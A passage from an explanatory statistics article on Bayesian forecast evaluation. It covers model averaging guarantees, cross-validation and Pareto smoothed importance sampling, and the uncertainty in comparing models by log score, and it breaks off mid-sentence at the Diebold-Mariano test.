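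The most important answer in practice is that few analysts believe their models. They often choose a normal likelihood and an N(0, 1) prior because these make the calculations easy. The objection applies to someone who holds the beliefs a model expresses, but not to a set of assumptions that nobody holds. Updating also can't repair a bad list of models. Mattei quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who warned that we can use probability theory to compare the hypotheses we have specified, but not to invent new ones. A posterior probability close to one may therefore mean only that the other models on the list are even worse.

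### How much does averaging over parameters gain?

If forecasts are the test, a forecast that allows for uncertainty about μ should do better than one that ignores it. John Aitchison published such a comparison in 1975, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The calculation is short for a normal mean.

Suppose that n measurements come from N(μ, 1) and the prior on μ is flat, so that it favours no value. The posterior is then N(m, 1/n), where m is the sample mean. The plug-in forecast for a new measurement is N(m, 1) and the posterior predictive distribution is N(m, 1 + 1/n). For a forecast N(m, v), the divergence from the truth is

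½ [log v + (1 + (μ − m)²)/v − 1]

The squared error (μ − m)² is 1/n on average. For the plug-in forecast, v = 1, so the logarithm is zero and the expected divergence is 1/(2n). For the posterior predictive distribution, v = 1 + 1/n, so the fraction averages exactly 1 and cancels the −1. This leaves ½ log(1 + 1/n), which is always smaller than 1/(2n). The results in nats are:

| Measurements | Plug-in | Posterior predictive | Difference |
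|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.347 | 0.153 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.112 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.0500 | 0.0477 | 0.0023 |
| 100 | 0.00500 | 0.00498 | 0.00002 |

The true mean μ doesn't appear in either formula, so the averaged forecast has the better expected score for every value of μ. But the gain shrinks quickly, becoming about a hundred times smaller with ten times as much data. Averaging corrects only the width of the forecast, and most of the expected loss comes from the error in the centre m, which is the same for both forecasts. Given that centre, the best variance is 1 + 1/n, and the plug-in forecast's variance is too small by 1/n. Near the best value, the expected log score rises with the square of the shortfall, so being slightly too narrow raises it by only about 1/(4n²).

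The gain is larger when more is unknown. If the noise variance is also unknown, a forecaster with 10 measurements might plug in the sample mean and the usual sample variance, which gives an expected divergence of 0.150 nats. With the standard vague prior, the posterior predictive distribution is a t distribution, and its expected divergence is 0.104 nats. Its heavier tails allow for the chance that the sample variance is too low. The difference of 0.046 nats is about 20 times the gain in the table for 10 measurements.

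In a regression with known noise variance and p coefficients, the same two formulas apply, with 1/n replaced by a quantity that averages p/n over the points used for fitting. At a point where this quantity equals its average, a regression with 50 coefficients and 100 observations gains as much per forecast from averaging as one with 5 coefficients and 10 observations. In both cases, the expected divergence is 0.250 for the plug-in forecast and 0.203 for the averaged one.

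With an informative prior, averaging doesn't improve the forecast for every value of μ. The free-mean model uses the prior N(0, 1), and after four measurements its expected divergence is 0.074 + 0.017μ². This is lower than the 0.125 of the plug-in forecast N(m, 1) when μ is within about 1.74 of zero, a range to which the prior gives a probability of 92 per cent. But if μ is 3, the divergence is 0.224 and the plug-in forecast is much better. The Bayesian forecast's advantage holds on average over the prior, so an analyst whose prior is centred far from the true μ may never benefit from it.

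### What BMA guarantees under the log score

The same kind of guarantee exists for averaging over models. David Madigan and Adrian Raftery published it in 1994. Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the forecasts of the models on the list, let w₁, w₂ and so on be their posterior probabilities, and let p = Σ wₖfₖ be the BMA forecast. Take any other forecast q. If the new observation comes from p, the expected log score of q minus that of BMA is

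∫ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)] dy

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p, which we have shown is never negative. Choosing one of the models as q gives Madigan and Raftery's result that BMA's expected log score is at least as good as that of any single model on the list. If we replace the model label with a parameter and the sum with an integral, the same steps show that the posterior predictive distribution has the lowest divergence on average over the posterior.

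The theorem assumes that the new observation comes from p, the averaged model itself, and takes the expectation under that model. Mattei calls this a strong assumption. In the running example, it gives BMA an expected gain of about 0.034 nats over the free-mean model and 0.073 over the fixed-mean model, and neither figure depends on the actual source of the measurements. The theorem is in effect propriety with the BMA forecast in place of the truth, so it also holds for the CRPS and every other proper score. It holds for any forecaster too, so the person in the desert who is 99 per cent sure of rain also expects to get a better score than everyone else.

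Writers sometimes state the guarantee without this condition. Steel's *Bayesian Model Averaging and Forecasting* cites one result that BMA minimises expected squared error provided the list of models is exhaustive, and another that BMA is optimal under the log score, but it states no condition for the second. The proof shows that the log-score result also requires an exhaustive list.

For example, if model A gives rain a probability of 0.8, model B gives it 0.4, and the two models have equal posterior probabilities, Bayesian model averaging (BMA) forecasts 0.6. The table gives the expected log score of each forecast for four possible values of the real chance of rain.

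| Forecast | Real chance 0.6 | 0.8 (A is right) | 0.4 (B is right) | 0.95 (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.778 | 0.500 | 1.055 | 0.292 |
| Model B | 0.754 | 0.835 | 0.673 | 0.896 |
| BMA | 0.673 | 0.592 | 0.754 | 0.531 |

Whichever of A and B is right beats BMA. But BMA has the best average over the two cases, because it never scores far below the right model, while the wrong model scores much worse. The column for 0.6 contains these averages and is the only one the theorem covers. If the real chance is 0.95, model A beats BMA by 0.24 nats. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because 0.95 wasn't one of the possibilities being averaged over.

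A weaker guarantee holds for any data whatsoever. Suppose the analyst forecasts observations one at a time and updates the BMA weights after each one. Mattei sets out the factorisation behind this, which goes back at least to Dawid's prequential work: the product of a model's successive forecast densities is its marginal likelihood. For BMA, the corresponding product is the average of the models' marginal likelihoods, weighted by their prior probabilities. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every model k,

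total log score of BMA ≤ total log score of model k + log(1/prior probability of model k)

With two models and equal prior probabilities, BMA can never fall more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, behind the better one in total log score, no matter how long the series is or where the data come from. In the example, it is 0.10 nats behind the free-mean model after the first four measurements. The limit grows slowly with the number of models, reaching 10.4 nats for 32,768 equally probable ones. This guarantee is of little use if all the models are bad, and another mixture of the same models might do much better.

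Mattei also describes a result from PAC-Bayes, a branch of machine-learning theory, that Pascal Germain and colleagues published in 2016. It gives a floor for expected predictive performance that holds with high probability even if no model on the list is true, provided that extreme log-likelihoods are rare enough. The floor is higher for BMA than for the most probable single model. A forecast with a lower floor may still perform better, though, and Mattei acknowledges that other ways of combining models sometimes beat BMA.

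The gap between the two floors suggests a rough rule for when averaging is worthwhile. The gap equals −log(posterior probability of the best model)/n, so it is small when one model dominates or there are many observations. In the running example, the top probability is 0.55 after four measurements, so the rule gives a gain of 0.15 nats. This is more than four times the gain over the free-mean model expected under BMA.

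### Does the advantage appear in real data?

None of these guarantees establishes that BMA beats ordinary model selection on real data, so the evidence has to come from forecasts of actual outcomes. A well-known example in the tutorial by Hoeting and colleagues uses a Mayo Clinic trial, run from 1974 to 1984, that compared the drug DPCA with a placebo in 312 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sroka, Lee and colleagues, 2006) reproduces the results.

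Eight patients had missing data, which left 304. The model could include any subset of 15 variables, which were the treatment and 14 patient characteristics such as age and bilirubin level, so there were 32,768 possible models. The most probable model had a posterior probability of only 17 per cent. Stepwise selection, which started with all the variables and dropped the least useful one at a time, led to the same model. An analyst who followed the usual practice would have reported this model and ignored the others, which together had 83 per cent of the posterior probability.

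To test the forecasts, Hoeting and colleagues split the patients at random into two halves with 61 deaths in each, fitted the models to one half and scored them on the other. The models were Cox regressions, which multiply a baseline risk of death that changes over time by a factor that depends on the patient's characteristics. A Cox regression leaves the baseline unspecified, so it doesn't give the full distribution of survival times that the ordinary log score requires.

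The tutorial therefore used the partial predictive score, which *Bayesian Model Averaging in Proportional Hazard Models* had introduced in 1997. At each death, the analyst finds the probability that the model gave to the patient who died, out of all the patients still under observation. The score is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. It is a log score for predicting which patient dies next, and it doesn't test how well a model predicts the time of death.

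The table also shows how well each method sorted the 152 test patients into risk groups.

| Method | Partial predictive score | Patients rated high risk | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMA | 217.1 | 53 | 43 (81%) |
| Stepwise selection | 220.7 | 57 | 43 (75%) |
| Most probable model | 221.6 | 64 | 46 (72%) |

Stepwise selection and choosing the most probable model led to the same model on the full data, but their scores differ here because each method chose again using half the patients. A fourth method, which used a model that Fleming and Harrington had selected by hand in 1991, has a score of 22.8 in Sroka and colleagues' table. This is almost certainly a misprint, probably for 222.8, because a score of 22.8 would mean that the model typically gave a probability of 69 per cent to the patient who died next, out of everyone still at risk.

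Sroka and colleagues repeat the claim that BMA predicts who is at risk "6% more effectively" than the stepwise model. The figure matches the difference of 3.6 nats over 61 deaths, which is 0.059 nats per death, and e^0.059 is 1.06. So BMA gave the patient who died a probability about 6 per cent higher on geometric average, roughly 2.85 per cent against 2.68 per cent. A forecast that treated everyone alike would give each patient 1 per cent when 100 were still at risk. The claim does not mean that BMA identified 6 per cent more of the deaths.

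BMA and stepwise selection each put 43 of the 61 deaths in the high-risk group. BMA's group included 10 survivors, a small improvement on the 14 in stepwise selection's. The most probable model put 46 deaths and 18 survivors in its high-risk group. Which of these is preferable depends on what a doctor would do for a high-risk patient.

David Draper, in a comment published with the tutorial, called the comparison "hardly a rousing victory for BMA". He added standard errors to the death rates in the high-risk groups, which were 81 ± 5 per cent for BMA, 75 ± 6 for stepwise selection and 72 ± 6 for the most probable model. The gap between BMA and stepwise selection is about as large as the standard error of either rate. Among patients rated at low or medium risk, the death rates were 18 per cent for BMA, 19 for stepwise selection and 17 for the most probable model. The tutorial had stated that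 BMA's rate was lower than both of the others, but it was lower only than the rate for stepwise selection.

The scores have no standard errors, and we can't tell from a total whether BMA did slightly better on most deaths or much better on a few. Another random split would have changed the patients in the test half, the fitted models and perhaps the order of the methods. Draper thought that averaging over many splits would probably show a statistically significant advantage for BMA, though still not a large one in practice.

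The other evidence from this group also favors BMA but is less independent than it looks. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Survival Analysis Improves Predictive Performance* (1996) reported gains that "could be clinically useful" in two examples, one of which was the same liver trial. The 1997 article that introduced the partial predictive score used different data, on strokes in the Cardiovascular Health Study, and again found that BMA predicted better than standard model selection. Raftery, Madigan and Volinsky worked on both articles and the tutorial.

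Draper also questioned why the liver comparison did not include a Cox regression with all 15 variables. If selection does badly because it drops useful variables, keeping them all might achieve much of BMA's improvement. Draper tested this on another example from the tutorial, which predicts men's body fat from 13 measurements such as weight and waist size. Nominal 90 per cent forecast intervals from the model with all 13 predictors contained 86.4 per cent of the new observations, with a standard error of 3.3 points. This was closer to 90 per cent than any of the standard selection methods came, although BMA did at least as well.

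Draper then simulated a data set with the same means and correlations but 2,510 observations instead of 251. The intervals from the full model now contained 89.2 per cent of the new observations, with a standard error of 0.9. The model was fitted to 1,420 observations with only 13 predictors, so p/n is below 0.01. At that ratio, the formulas for a regression with known noise variance imply that averaging over the coefficients gains about 0.00002 nats per forecast.

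## How is performance on unseen data estimated from the data at hand?

An analyst who has no new data can hide part of the existing data, fit the model to the rest and score its forecasts of the hidden part. In the liver trial, the hidden part was a random half of the patients. With a held-out test set like this, the model is fitted to fewer patients than are available, and the result depends on the split. K-fold cross-validation reduces both problems. The analyst divides the data at random into K parts, often 5 or 10, hides each part in turn and adds up the scores, so every observation gets a forecast from a model fitted without it. In leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO), each part is a single observation.

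Suppose the four measurements in the running example were 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.7. To score the last one, LOO fits the free-mean model to the first three, which gives the forecast N(0.375, 1.25) and a log score of 1.73. The four log scores add up to 5.06, so the estimated elpd is −5.06. The forecast fitted to all four measurements, N(0.64, 1.2), has a total of 4.67, which is 0.39 nats lower because it is scored on the same data used to fit it. The fixed-mean model has nothing to fit, so its total is 5.66 either way.

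Holding out data makes a model look slightly worse than it will be when fitted to all the data. For a normal mean with a flat prior, the expected divergence after 10 measurements is 0.048 nats per forecast. LOO fits the model to 9 of the 10, which raises the divergence to 0.053. Five-fold cross-validation raises it to 0.059, and holding out half the data raises it to 0.091.

The designs also differ in the kind of new data they imitate.

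| Design | Hidden at each step | New data it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set | One fixed part | More data like that part |
| Forecasting forward in time | Everything after a given date | The next values of the series |
| K-fold | A random 1/K of the data | More observations from the same source |
| LOO | One observation | One more observation from the same source |
| Leave-one-group-out | All observations in one group | A group the model has not seen |

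A held-out test set is the most flexible of these methods, since the analyst can withhold a random sample, the latest year of data or an entire hospital.

### Time series and new groups

LOO can greatly overestimate how well a model forecasts a time series. The prediction for 1930 can draw on the values for both 1929 and 1931, but a forecaster at the end of 1929 would have had only past values.

*Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) illustrates the problem with a simulated series of 2,000 points, in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus standard normal noise. The series also has a small measurement error, which the following figures ignore. A value has a variance of 1 given only the past, but 1/(1 + 0.9²), or 0.55, given the values on both sides. LOO therefore overstates the model's forecasting performance by 0.30 nats per point at one step ahead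 and by 1.06 nats at ten steps ahead, where the variance is 4.62. The article's remedy is to leave out, along with each target, a group of observations chosen to match the forecasting task.

The error differs between models, so it affects comparisons. For example, a rival model might ignore the order of the values and always forecast their long-run distribution, which has a variance of 5.26. LOO puts the time-series model ahead of this rival by 1.13 nats per point, but the real advantage is 0.83 nats one step ahead and only 0.06 at ten steps. LOO does correctly measure how well each model would fill in a missing value.

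The direct remedy is to predict each observation using only earlier ones, as in Dawid's prequential approach. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, compared this with LOO on the water level of Lake Huron from 1875 to 1972. Their model predicted each year from the previous four, and they required at least 20 years of data before the first forecast. The 78 forecasts had an elpd of −93.5, and LOO gave −88.9. In simulations with six types of series, LOO was too optimistic for every type except a constant level with independent noise, and most of all for series with a trend.

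Grouped data cause a similar problem. Suppose schools' average exam scores have a variance of 1, pupils' scores vary around their school's average with a variance of 1, and each school has 20 pupils. LOO hides one pupil but keeps 19 schoolmates. If the overall mean is known, the schoolmates' scores reduce the variance of the school's average to 0.05, so the forecast for the hidden pupil has a variance of 1.05. For a pupil at a new school, the variance is 2, and the expected log score is 0.32 nats worse. Leave-one-group-out hides the whole school and scores the joint forecast for all its pupils. That forecast can use the other schools to estimate how much schools vary, but it uses no data from the hidden school.

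### LOO from a single fit

Fitting a Bayesian model by simulation can take hours, so refitting it once for every observation is often impractical. There is a shortcut for models in which the observations are independent given the parameters θ. Write "all" for the whole data set and "rest" for the data without observation yᵢ. Adding yᵢ to the rest by Bayes' theorem gives

p(θ | all) = p(θ | rest) × p(yᵢ | θ) / p(yᵢ | rest)

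and rearranging gives

p(θ | rest) = p(θ | all) × p(yᵢ | rest) / p(yᵢ | θ)

To remove yᵢ, the analyst therefore keeps the posterior draws from the full data and weights each one by 1/p(yᵢ | θ). Draws that made yᵢ likely lose weight, since yᵢ had helped to make them probable. Integrating both sides over θ gives 1 on the left, so

p(yᵢ | rest) = 1 / ∫ [1/p(yᵢ | θ)] p(θ | all) dθ

With S draws θ₁, …, θ_S from the full posterior, the estimate is

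p(yᵢ | rest) ≈ S / Σ [1/p(yᵢ | θₛ)]

which is the harmonic mean of the likelihood values. One fit thus provides the LOO forecast density for every observation. Statisticians call this importance sampling, meaning that they draw from one distribution and use weights to represent another.

A harmonic mean depends heavily on its smallest values. Suppose 999 draws give yᵢ a density of 0.2 and one draw gives it 0.0001. The harmonic mean is then 0.067, and the one low draw raises the log score from 1.61 to 2.71. A second run of the simulation might contain no such draws or three of them.

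The weights can have infinite variance. For a measurement y with noise variance 1, the weight is proportional to exp((y − μ)²/2), which grows very fast as μ moves away from y. If the posterior of μ has variance v, its density falls roughly like exp(−μ²/(2v)). To find the variance of the weights, we integrate the squared weight, which is proportional to exp((y − μ)²), against this density. The integral is finite only if v is below 1/2. In the free-mean model, v is 1/(n + 1) after n measurements, so the variance is infinite with one measurement and finite with two or more.

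The same calculation works for a regression with known noise variance if v is replaced by the observation's leverage. Leverage is the posterior variance of the observation's fitted mean divided by the noise variance, and it is high for unusual cases, such as the only patient over 90. If an observation's leverage is 1/2 or more, its weights have infinite variance, however large the rest of the data set is.

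Any finite set of weights has a finite sample variance, so infinite variance isn't obvious from a single run. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, demonstrate the problem with 100 repeated runs, using draws from one exponential distribution to represent another with three times the mean. (The article calls 1 and 1/3 rates, but they must be means, because otherwise the weights would be bounded.) Even after 100,000 draws, the plain importance sampling estimates made sudden large jumps.

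### Pareto smoothing and the 0.7 threshold

Their remedy, Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS), replaces the largest weights with more stable ones. From S draws, it takes the S/5 or 3√S largest weights, whichever is fewer (about 190 when S is 4,000). It fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for the upper tail of a distribution, to these weights. In this example, it then replaces the largest weight with the expected largest of 190 draws from the fitted distribution, the second largest with the expected second largest, and so on. Finally, it caps the new weights at the largest original weight. The smoothing introduces a small bias but greatly reduces the variation between runs.

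The shape parameter k of the fitted distribution also serves as a warning. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that the distribution's m-th moment exists only if k is below 1/m, so the variance is finite for k below 1/2 and the mean for k below 1. In the normal example, k equals the leverage, so it is 0.2 after four measurements. In practice, analysts estimate k from the weights, and an outlier can raise this estimate even when its leverage is low.

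The usual threshold of 0.7 lies above the point where the variance becomes infinite. Vehtari and colleagues chose it because smoothed estimates remained useful up to about 0.7 in their simulations, while above that the error fell too slowly with more draws. With few draws the limit is lower. The software documentation *Diagnostics for Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS)* gives it as the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), where S is the number of draws, and *Pareto-khat diagnostics* puts it at 0.62 for 400 draws. The 0.7 limit is practical because, by the same formula, a k of 0.7 needs about 2,200 draws, while 0.8 needs 100,000 and 0.9 needs ten billion.

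The same technique speeds up forecasting. When a new observation arrives, the analyst multiplies each draw's weight by the likelihood of that observation, and refits the model only when k exceeds 0.7. For Lake Huron, Bürkner and colleagues needed three refits during the 78 forecasts, and their elpd of −93.6 was within 0.2 nats of the exact value. For a series of cherry blossom dates in Kyoto that begins in the ninth century, they needed six refits for 727 forecasts, and their elpd was within 0.8 nats of the exact value.

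### Can refitting give the wrong answer?

Researchers usually tested these shortcuts against refitting the model separately for every held-out part, and treated the refitted results as exact. Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, show that these results can be badly wrong. After each refit, the likelihood of the held-out observation is averaged over a finite number of posterior draws, and the logarithm is taken. Although this average is unbiased, its logarithm is too low in expectation.

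For example, suppose one draw in 10,000 gives the hidden observation a density of 0.5 and the rest give it 10⁻¹². The true log density is −9.9, but a run of 4,000 draws has a 67 per cent chance of missing all the high-density draws, and its estimate is then −27.6. PSIS has the opposite bias because it takes minus the logarithm of an average weight. If a run misses the few draws with huge weights, the estimate is too high and the model looks better than it is.

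To measure these errors, Vehtari and Bockting needed a better reference. Their method, the CV bridge, estimates p(yᵢ | rest) as a ratio: the marginal likelihood of all the data divided by that of the rest. It uses draws from both the full posterior and the posterior without yᵢ, in a formula that prevents any single draw from dominating. The method was accurate enough to be the reference for 21 of their 24 basic combinations of model and data, and they used related methods for the other three.

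They then added 13 versions in which they integrated out the parameters specific to each group, for a total of 37 combinations. Of these, 19 tested LOO and 18 tested leave-one-group-out. They ran each applicable method 100 times with 4,000 draws on the same data, so variation between runs came from the computation alone. They knew each run's error to within about 0.1 nats.

Brute force was nearly unbiased in most of the basic combinations but failed in three situations:

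- The likelihood was too narrow for a few observations. A Poisson model of cockroach counts had an elpd 17 nats too low, and another model had one 78 nats too low. Quadrupling the number of draws reduced the second error only to 69.
- There were many hidden parts. In a model with 316 groups, small biases of about 0.016 nats each added up to 5.
- The hidden group had a lot of data. In two models with up to 120 observations per person, the elpd was about 48 nats too low, because few draws for an unknown person came close to fitting all of that person's data.

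An analyst with a single run has no reference for comparison, so Vehtari and Bockting also derived an error estimate for each method. It combines the random error of the total with a predicted bias. To predict the bias, they halve the squared standard error of each logarithm and add the results over the hidden parts. For brute force, they model the upper tail of the likelihood values to allow for large values that the run may have missed. They trust a result if its predicted error is below 1 nat and the result passes the method's other checks. For PSIS, the random errors of different observations are correlated because they all come from the same draws. Ignoring this correlation made the 95 per cent intervals too narrow, so they contained the error in only 81 per cent of runs.

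The rule rejected every brute-force run in the three situations above. It also rejected nearly all runs for two combinations where brute force was accurate. For PSIS, the predicted bias was of little use once k exceeded 0.7. In one model of the cockroach data, the predicted bias was about 10 nats and the real bias was 249 nats. In six other combinations, the predicted error was below 1 nat and the real error was between 1.1 and 3.4 nats, so only the check on k detected the problem. This is good evidence for keeping the 0.7 threshold alongside any estimate of total error.

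Their recommended workflow starts with the cheapest method and stops as soon as a result passes:

1. Fit the model to all the data.
2. Compute PSIS, and accept it if every k is at most 0.7 and the predicted error is below 1 nat.
3. If only a few values of k are too high, try moment matching, which shifts and rescales the draws to resemble the posterior without the hidden part. If this brings k below the threshold, accept the original PSIS estimate.
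4. Draw from a mixture of all the leave-one-out posteriors, balanced so that each has about the same share. This takes one more simulation run and keeps every weight at or below 1.
5. Integrate out the group-specific parameters, if there are any, and repeat the calculation.
6. Refit for every hidden part and combine those draws with the full-data draws in the CV bridge.

Moment matching is used only as a check because it sometimes made the estimate worse and led to some runs being accepted with errors of up to 2.6 nats. Balancing reduced the error of mixture sampling in 27 of 36 combinations. Integration was often the most effective step. In the leave-one-group-out tests, it reduced PSIS errors of 7 to 340 nats to less than 0.4, with one exception. But if the integration is inaccurate, the error is the same in every run and the diagnostics can't detect it. With one common approximation, the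 elpd was 22 nats too low and every run passed the diagnostics.

Vehtari and Bockting deliberately chose difficult cases, so their failure rates don't indicate how often the methods fail in ordinary use. The 1-nat limit is a convention. An error of 3 nats is serious if two models differ by 2 nats but harmless if they differ by 20. Even an accurate computation leaves the uncertainty that comes from having limited data, which is usually a larger concern. Sometimes the better response to a failure is to change the model. Brute force, PSIS and mixture sampling all failed on the Poisson model of the cockroach counts, but every method came within about 1 nat of the reference with a negative binomial model, which allows the counts to vary more.

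### Using a pretrained predictor instead

Montcho and Filippone (2026), in *Predictive-Context LOO*, propose using a pretrained neural network to avoid both refits and weights. The network, TabICL, takes a table of examples and forecasts the outcome for a new row without further training. The analyst fits the Bayesian model once, draws parameters from the posterior and simulates an outcome for every row except the target. The network then uses this simulated table to forecast the target row's outcome. The analyst repeats the simulation and forecast many times, averages the forecasts and scores the average against the real outcome.

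The average would equal the LOO forecast if the parameters were drawn from the posterior computed without the target and the network made ideal use of each table. In practice, neither condition holds. Montcho and Filippone show that the gap between the two forecasts is at most the sum of two terms, one for the network's imperfection and one for the target's influence on the posterior. In regular models, the second term shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

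That result concerns one observation at a time, but the errors add up over the data set. With an ideal network, the method would forecast each observation from all the data, including that observation. In the running example, the total log score would be 4.67 instead of 5.06. As n grows, the error per observation shrinks, but for a well-specified regular model the total error approaches about one nat per parameter. A comparison would then favour the model with more parameters, which is the bias that LOO is meant to remove.

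In their tests, the network's imperfection was the larger problem. The table shows the average absolute error in each observation's log density, compared with exact LOO.

| Data | Predictive-context LOO | PSIS |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Loss, 21 observations, three models | 0.30 to 0.61 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| South German Credit, 1,000 observations | 0.089 | 0.002 |
| California Housing, selected observations | 0.064 | 0.0002 |

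If the credit errors all had the same sign, they would add up to 89 nats. Errors shared by two models cancel in a comparison, but an analyst can't assume that the models share them. The method has no equivalent of the 0.7 threshold yet, and Montcho and Filippone acknowledge that PSIS is more accurate on these regular problems. The method may become more useful with better networks, or for hidden groups where importance weights often fail.

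### Scoring a forecast that exists only as draws

However the analyst chooses the hidden data, the forecast usually has no formula and exists only as simulation output. Krüger and colleagues compare four ways to turn that output into a distribution that can be scored:

- The mixture-of-parameters method averages the forecast distributions for the individual parameter draws. In the running example, it averages N(μ, 1) over the draws of μ.
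- The empirical distribution uses one simulated outcome per parameter draw and gives each outcome equal probability.
- Kernel smoothing replaces each simulated outcome with a narrow bell curve and averages the curves.
- The normal approximation uses only the mean and variance of the simulated outcomes.

The mixture method avoids the extra randomness of simulating outcomes. In the running example, the empirical distribution needs about nine times as many independent draws to estimate the probability of a value below 0.64 as accurately. But the mixture method requires a formula for the forecast given the parameters, which may not exist for a complicated function of several outcomes.

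Krüger and colleagues call a method consistent if the score divergence between its approximation and the exact posterior predictive distribution goes to zero as the number of draws grows. For the CRPS, the mixture and the empirical distribution are both consistent whenever the exact forecast has a finite mean and the simulation converges to the correct posterior. For the log score, their proof for the mixture also requires the outcomes to lie in a bounded interval and have a continuous density that is positive throughout it. They believe weaker conditions would be enough. The empirical distribution can't be used with the log score because it has no density.

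The difference arises because the CRPS divergence adds up squared gaps between cumulative probabilities, which are small far out in the tails, while the log score divergence depends on the ratio of the densities, which can be enormous where both densities are tiny. For example, the largest of 10,000 draws from N(0, 1) is typically about 3.85, and a standard rule gives each kernel a standard deviation of 0.17. An outcome of 6 is then almost 13 kernel standard deviations from the nearest draw, so its estimated log score is about 90 instead of the correct 18.9. The estimated CRPS is 5.43 instead of 5.44.

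The normal approximation avoids this instability but doesn't converge to the right answer unless the exact forecast is normal. Using it with the log score means judging forecasts only by their means and variances. The resulting score is still proper, but not strictly proper, because a skewed forecast gets the same score as a symmetric one with the same mean and variance.

In the main simulation, the exact forecast was a t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom, and successive draws were correlated, as they usually are in Bayesian computation. Over 1,000 repetitions, the mixture method was by far the most accurate. With only 150 draws, its median CRPS divergence was lower than that of kernel smoothing with 20,000. Under the log score, 50 draws were enough to do the same. Kernel smoothing's log score results also varied widely between repetitions, even with large samples.

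The same pattern appeared in 74 forecasts of quarterly US economic growth from 1996 to 2014, each using only the figures published by the forecast date, without later revisions. Across 16 runs of the simulation with different random seeds, the mixture method's average scores varied least under both rules.

Krüger and colleagues therefore recommend the mixture method where a formula is available, and the empirical distribution with the CRPS where it isn't. But for the log score, the mixture method computes the same average of likelihood values as brute-force cross-validation, so it can fail in the same way when an outcome is likely only under parameter values that the simulation rarely draws. A t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom is a mild test for this failure.

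## When is a difference in score large enough to count?

Suppose two models forecast the same 200 observations and model A's log score is better by an average of 0.02 nats per observation, or 4.0 nats in total. Another 200 observations from the same source would give a different total, so the analyst needs to know how much such totals vary.

The calculation should start from the difference in score on each observation. An outcome that surprises one model usually surprises the other, and this shared part cancels in the difference. For a correct normal forecast, the log score of one observation has a standard deviation of about 0.71 nats, so each model's total over 200 observations has a standard error of 10.0. Treating the two totals as independent would give their difference a standard error of 14.1. But suppose the 200 paired differences have a standard deviation of only 0.25. Then

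standard error of the total difference = √200 × 0.25 = 3.5

A 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −2.9 to 10.9 nats. Assuming a normal distribution, the probability that model A is better is 87 per cent, which is weak evidence. With the same mean and standard deviation per observation, it would take 625 observations for the difference to be two standard errors from zero. In the running example with four measurements, the free-mean model is ahead by 0.59 nats under LOO, with a paired standard error of 0.78.

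This standard error covers sampling error, which comes from limited data, but not the computational error that Vehtari and Bockting measured. If each model's total had an independent computational error of 1 nat, the combined standard error in the 200-observation example would rise from 3.5 to 3.8. More posterior draws would remove the increase but would not reduce the original 3.5.

### When the standard error is misleading

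In *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) found that this normal approximation can describe the error in a LOO comparison poorly when the models make similar predictions, when the data contain outliers that neither model allows for, or when there are few observations.

Their main simulation compared two linear regressions, one with an extra predictor. They varied the predictor's effect and used between 16 and 1,024 observations, with 2,000 simulated data sets for each setting. Because they knew the true distribution, they could compute the real difference in expected score between the two fitted models and check where it fell within the estimated uncertainty.

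The problem with similar models also appears in the running example. Suppose μ is 0 and the number of measurements n is large. Let m be the sample mean and Z = √n × m, which has a standard normal distribution. The free-mean model's forecast is centred very close to m, so it loses an average of m²/2 nats per new measurement to the fixed-mean model. Over n new measurements, the fixed-mean model's real lead is therefore Z²/2. LOO estimates this lead as 1 − Z²/2. Z²/2 has the opposite sign in the estimate because a sample mean far from 0 makes forecasts of new data worse, but the measurements that produced that mean seem to support it.

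The real lead and the estimate always add up to 1, so the estimate is low when the real lead is high. The free-mean model gets the better LOO score whenever Z² exceeds 2. This happens in about 16 per cent of data sets, regardless of n, and those are the data sets in which that model forecasts worst.

The paired standard error is about |Z| here, but the actual error is 1 − Z², which has a standard deviation of 1.41. The standard error is below 0.67 in half of all data sets. If Z is 0.2, the analyst sees a lead of 0.98 nats with a standard error of 0.2, but the real lead is 0.02 nats.

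Sivula and colleagues prove a matching result for regression. When the extra predictor has no effect, the skewness of the error tends to −2.83 as the data grow, which is the skewness of 1 − Z². A normal distribution has a skewness of zero. They also tried the Bayesian bootstrap, which reweights the observed differences at random instead of assuming a normal distribution, and found no practical benefit.

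An analyst loses little by choosing either of two models that predict almost equally well. If one model is the other plus an extra parameter, the posterior of that parameter may be more informative than the scores.

McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, consider it safe to choose between two models when the difference is above 4 nats. They advise extra care when it is below about 4, because the standard error may then be too small. In the example with μ = 0, LOO gives the free-mean model a false lead of more than 4 nats in only 0.16 per cent of data sets. But McLatchie and Vehtari's illustration assumes a standard error of 2, which gives a model that leads by 4 nats a 98 per cent probability of being better. With a standard error of 3.5 the probability is 87 per cent, so the analyst should look at both the difference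 and its standard error.

Sivula and colleagues tested the effect of outliers by shifting the mean of one observation by 20 standard deviations. This usually biased the LOO estimate of the difference, which could make it too large or too small, or even give it the wrong sign. A better standard error can't correct this bias. They therefore advise analysts to check the models and improve them if necessary before comparing their scores.

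With small data sets (fewer than about 100 observations), the standard error was usually too low. The same patterns appeared in six variants of the simulation, including a Poisson model, a hierarchical model and 10-fold cross-validation. The normal approximation worked well with 128 observations and an effect of 0.5, which together give a score difference of about 14 nats in the linear model.

### Forecast errors that persist over time

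The formula for the paired standard error treats the differences as independent. In a time series they often aren't, since a model that misses the start of a recession may do badly for several quarters in a row. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a widely used test for this situation in 1995, one of several that Krüger and colleagues list for comparing forecasts. It replaces the variance of the total difference with

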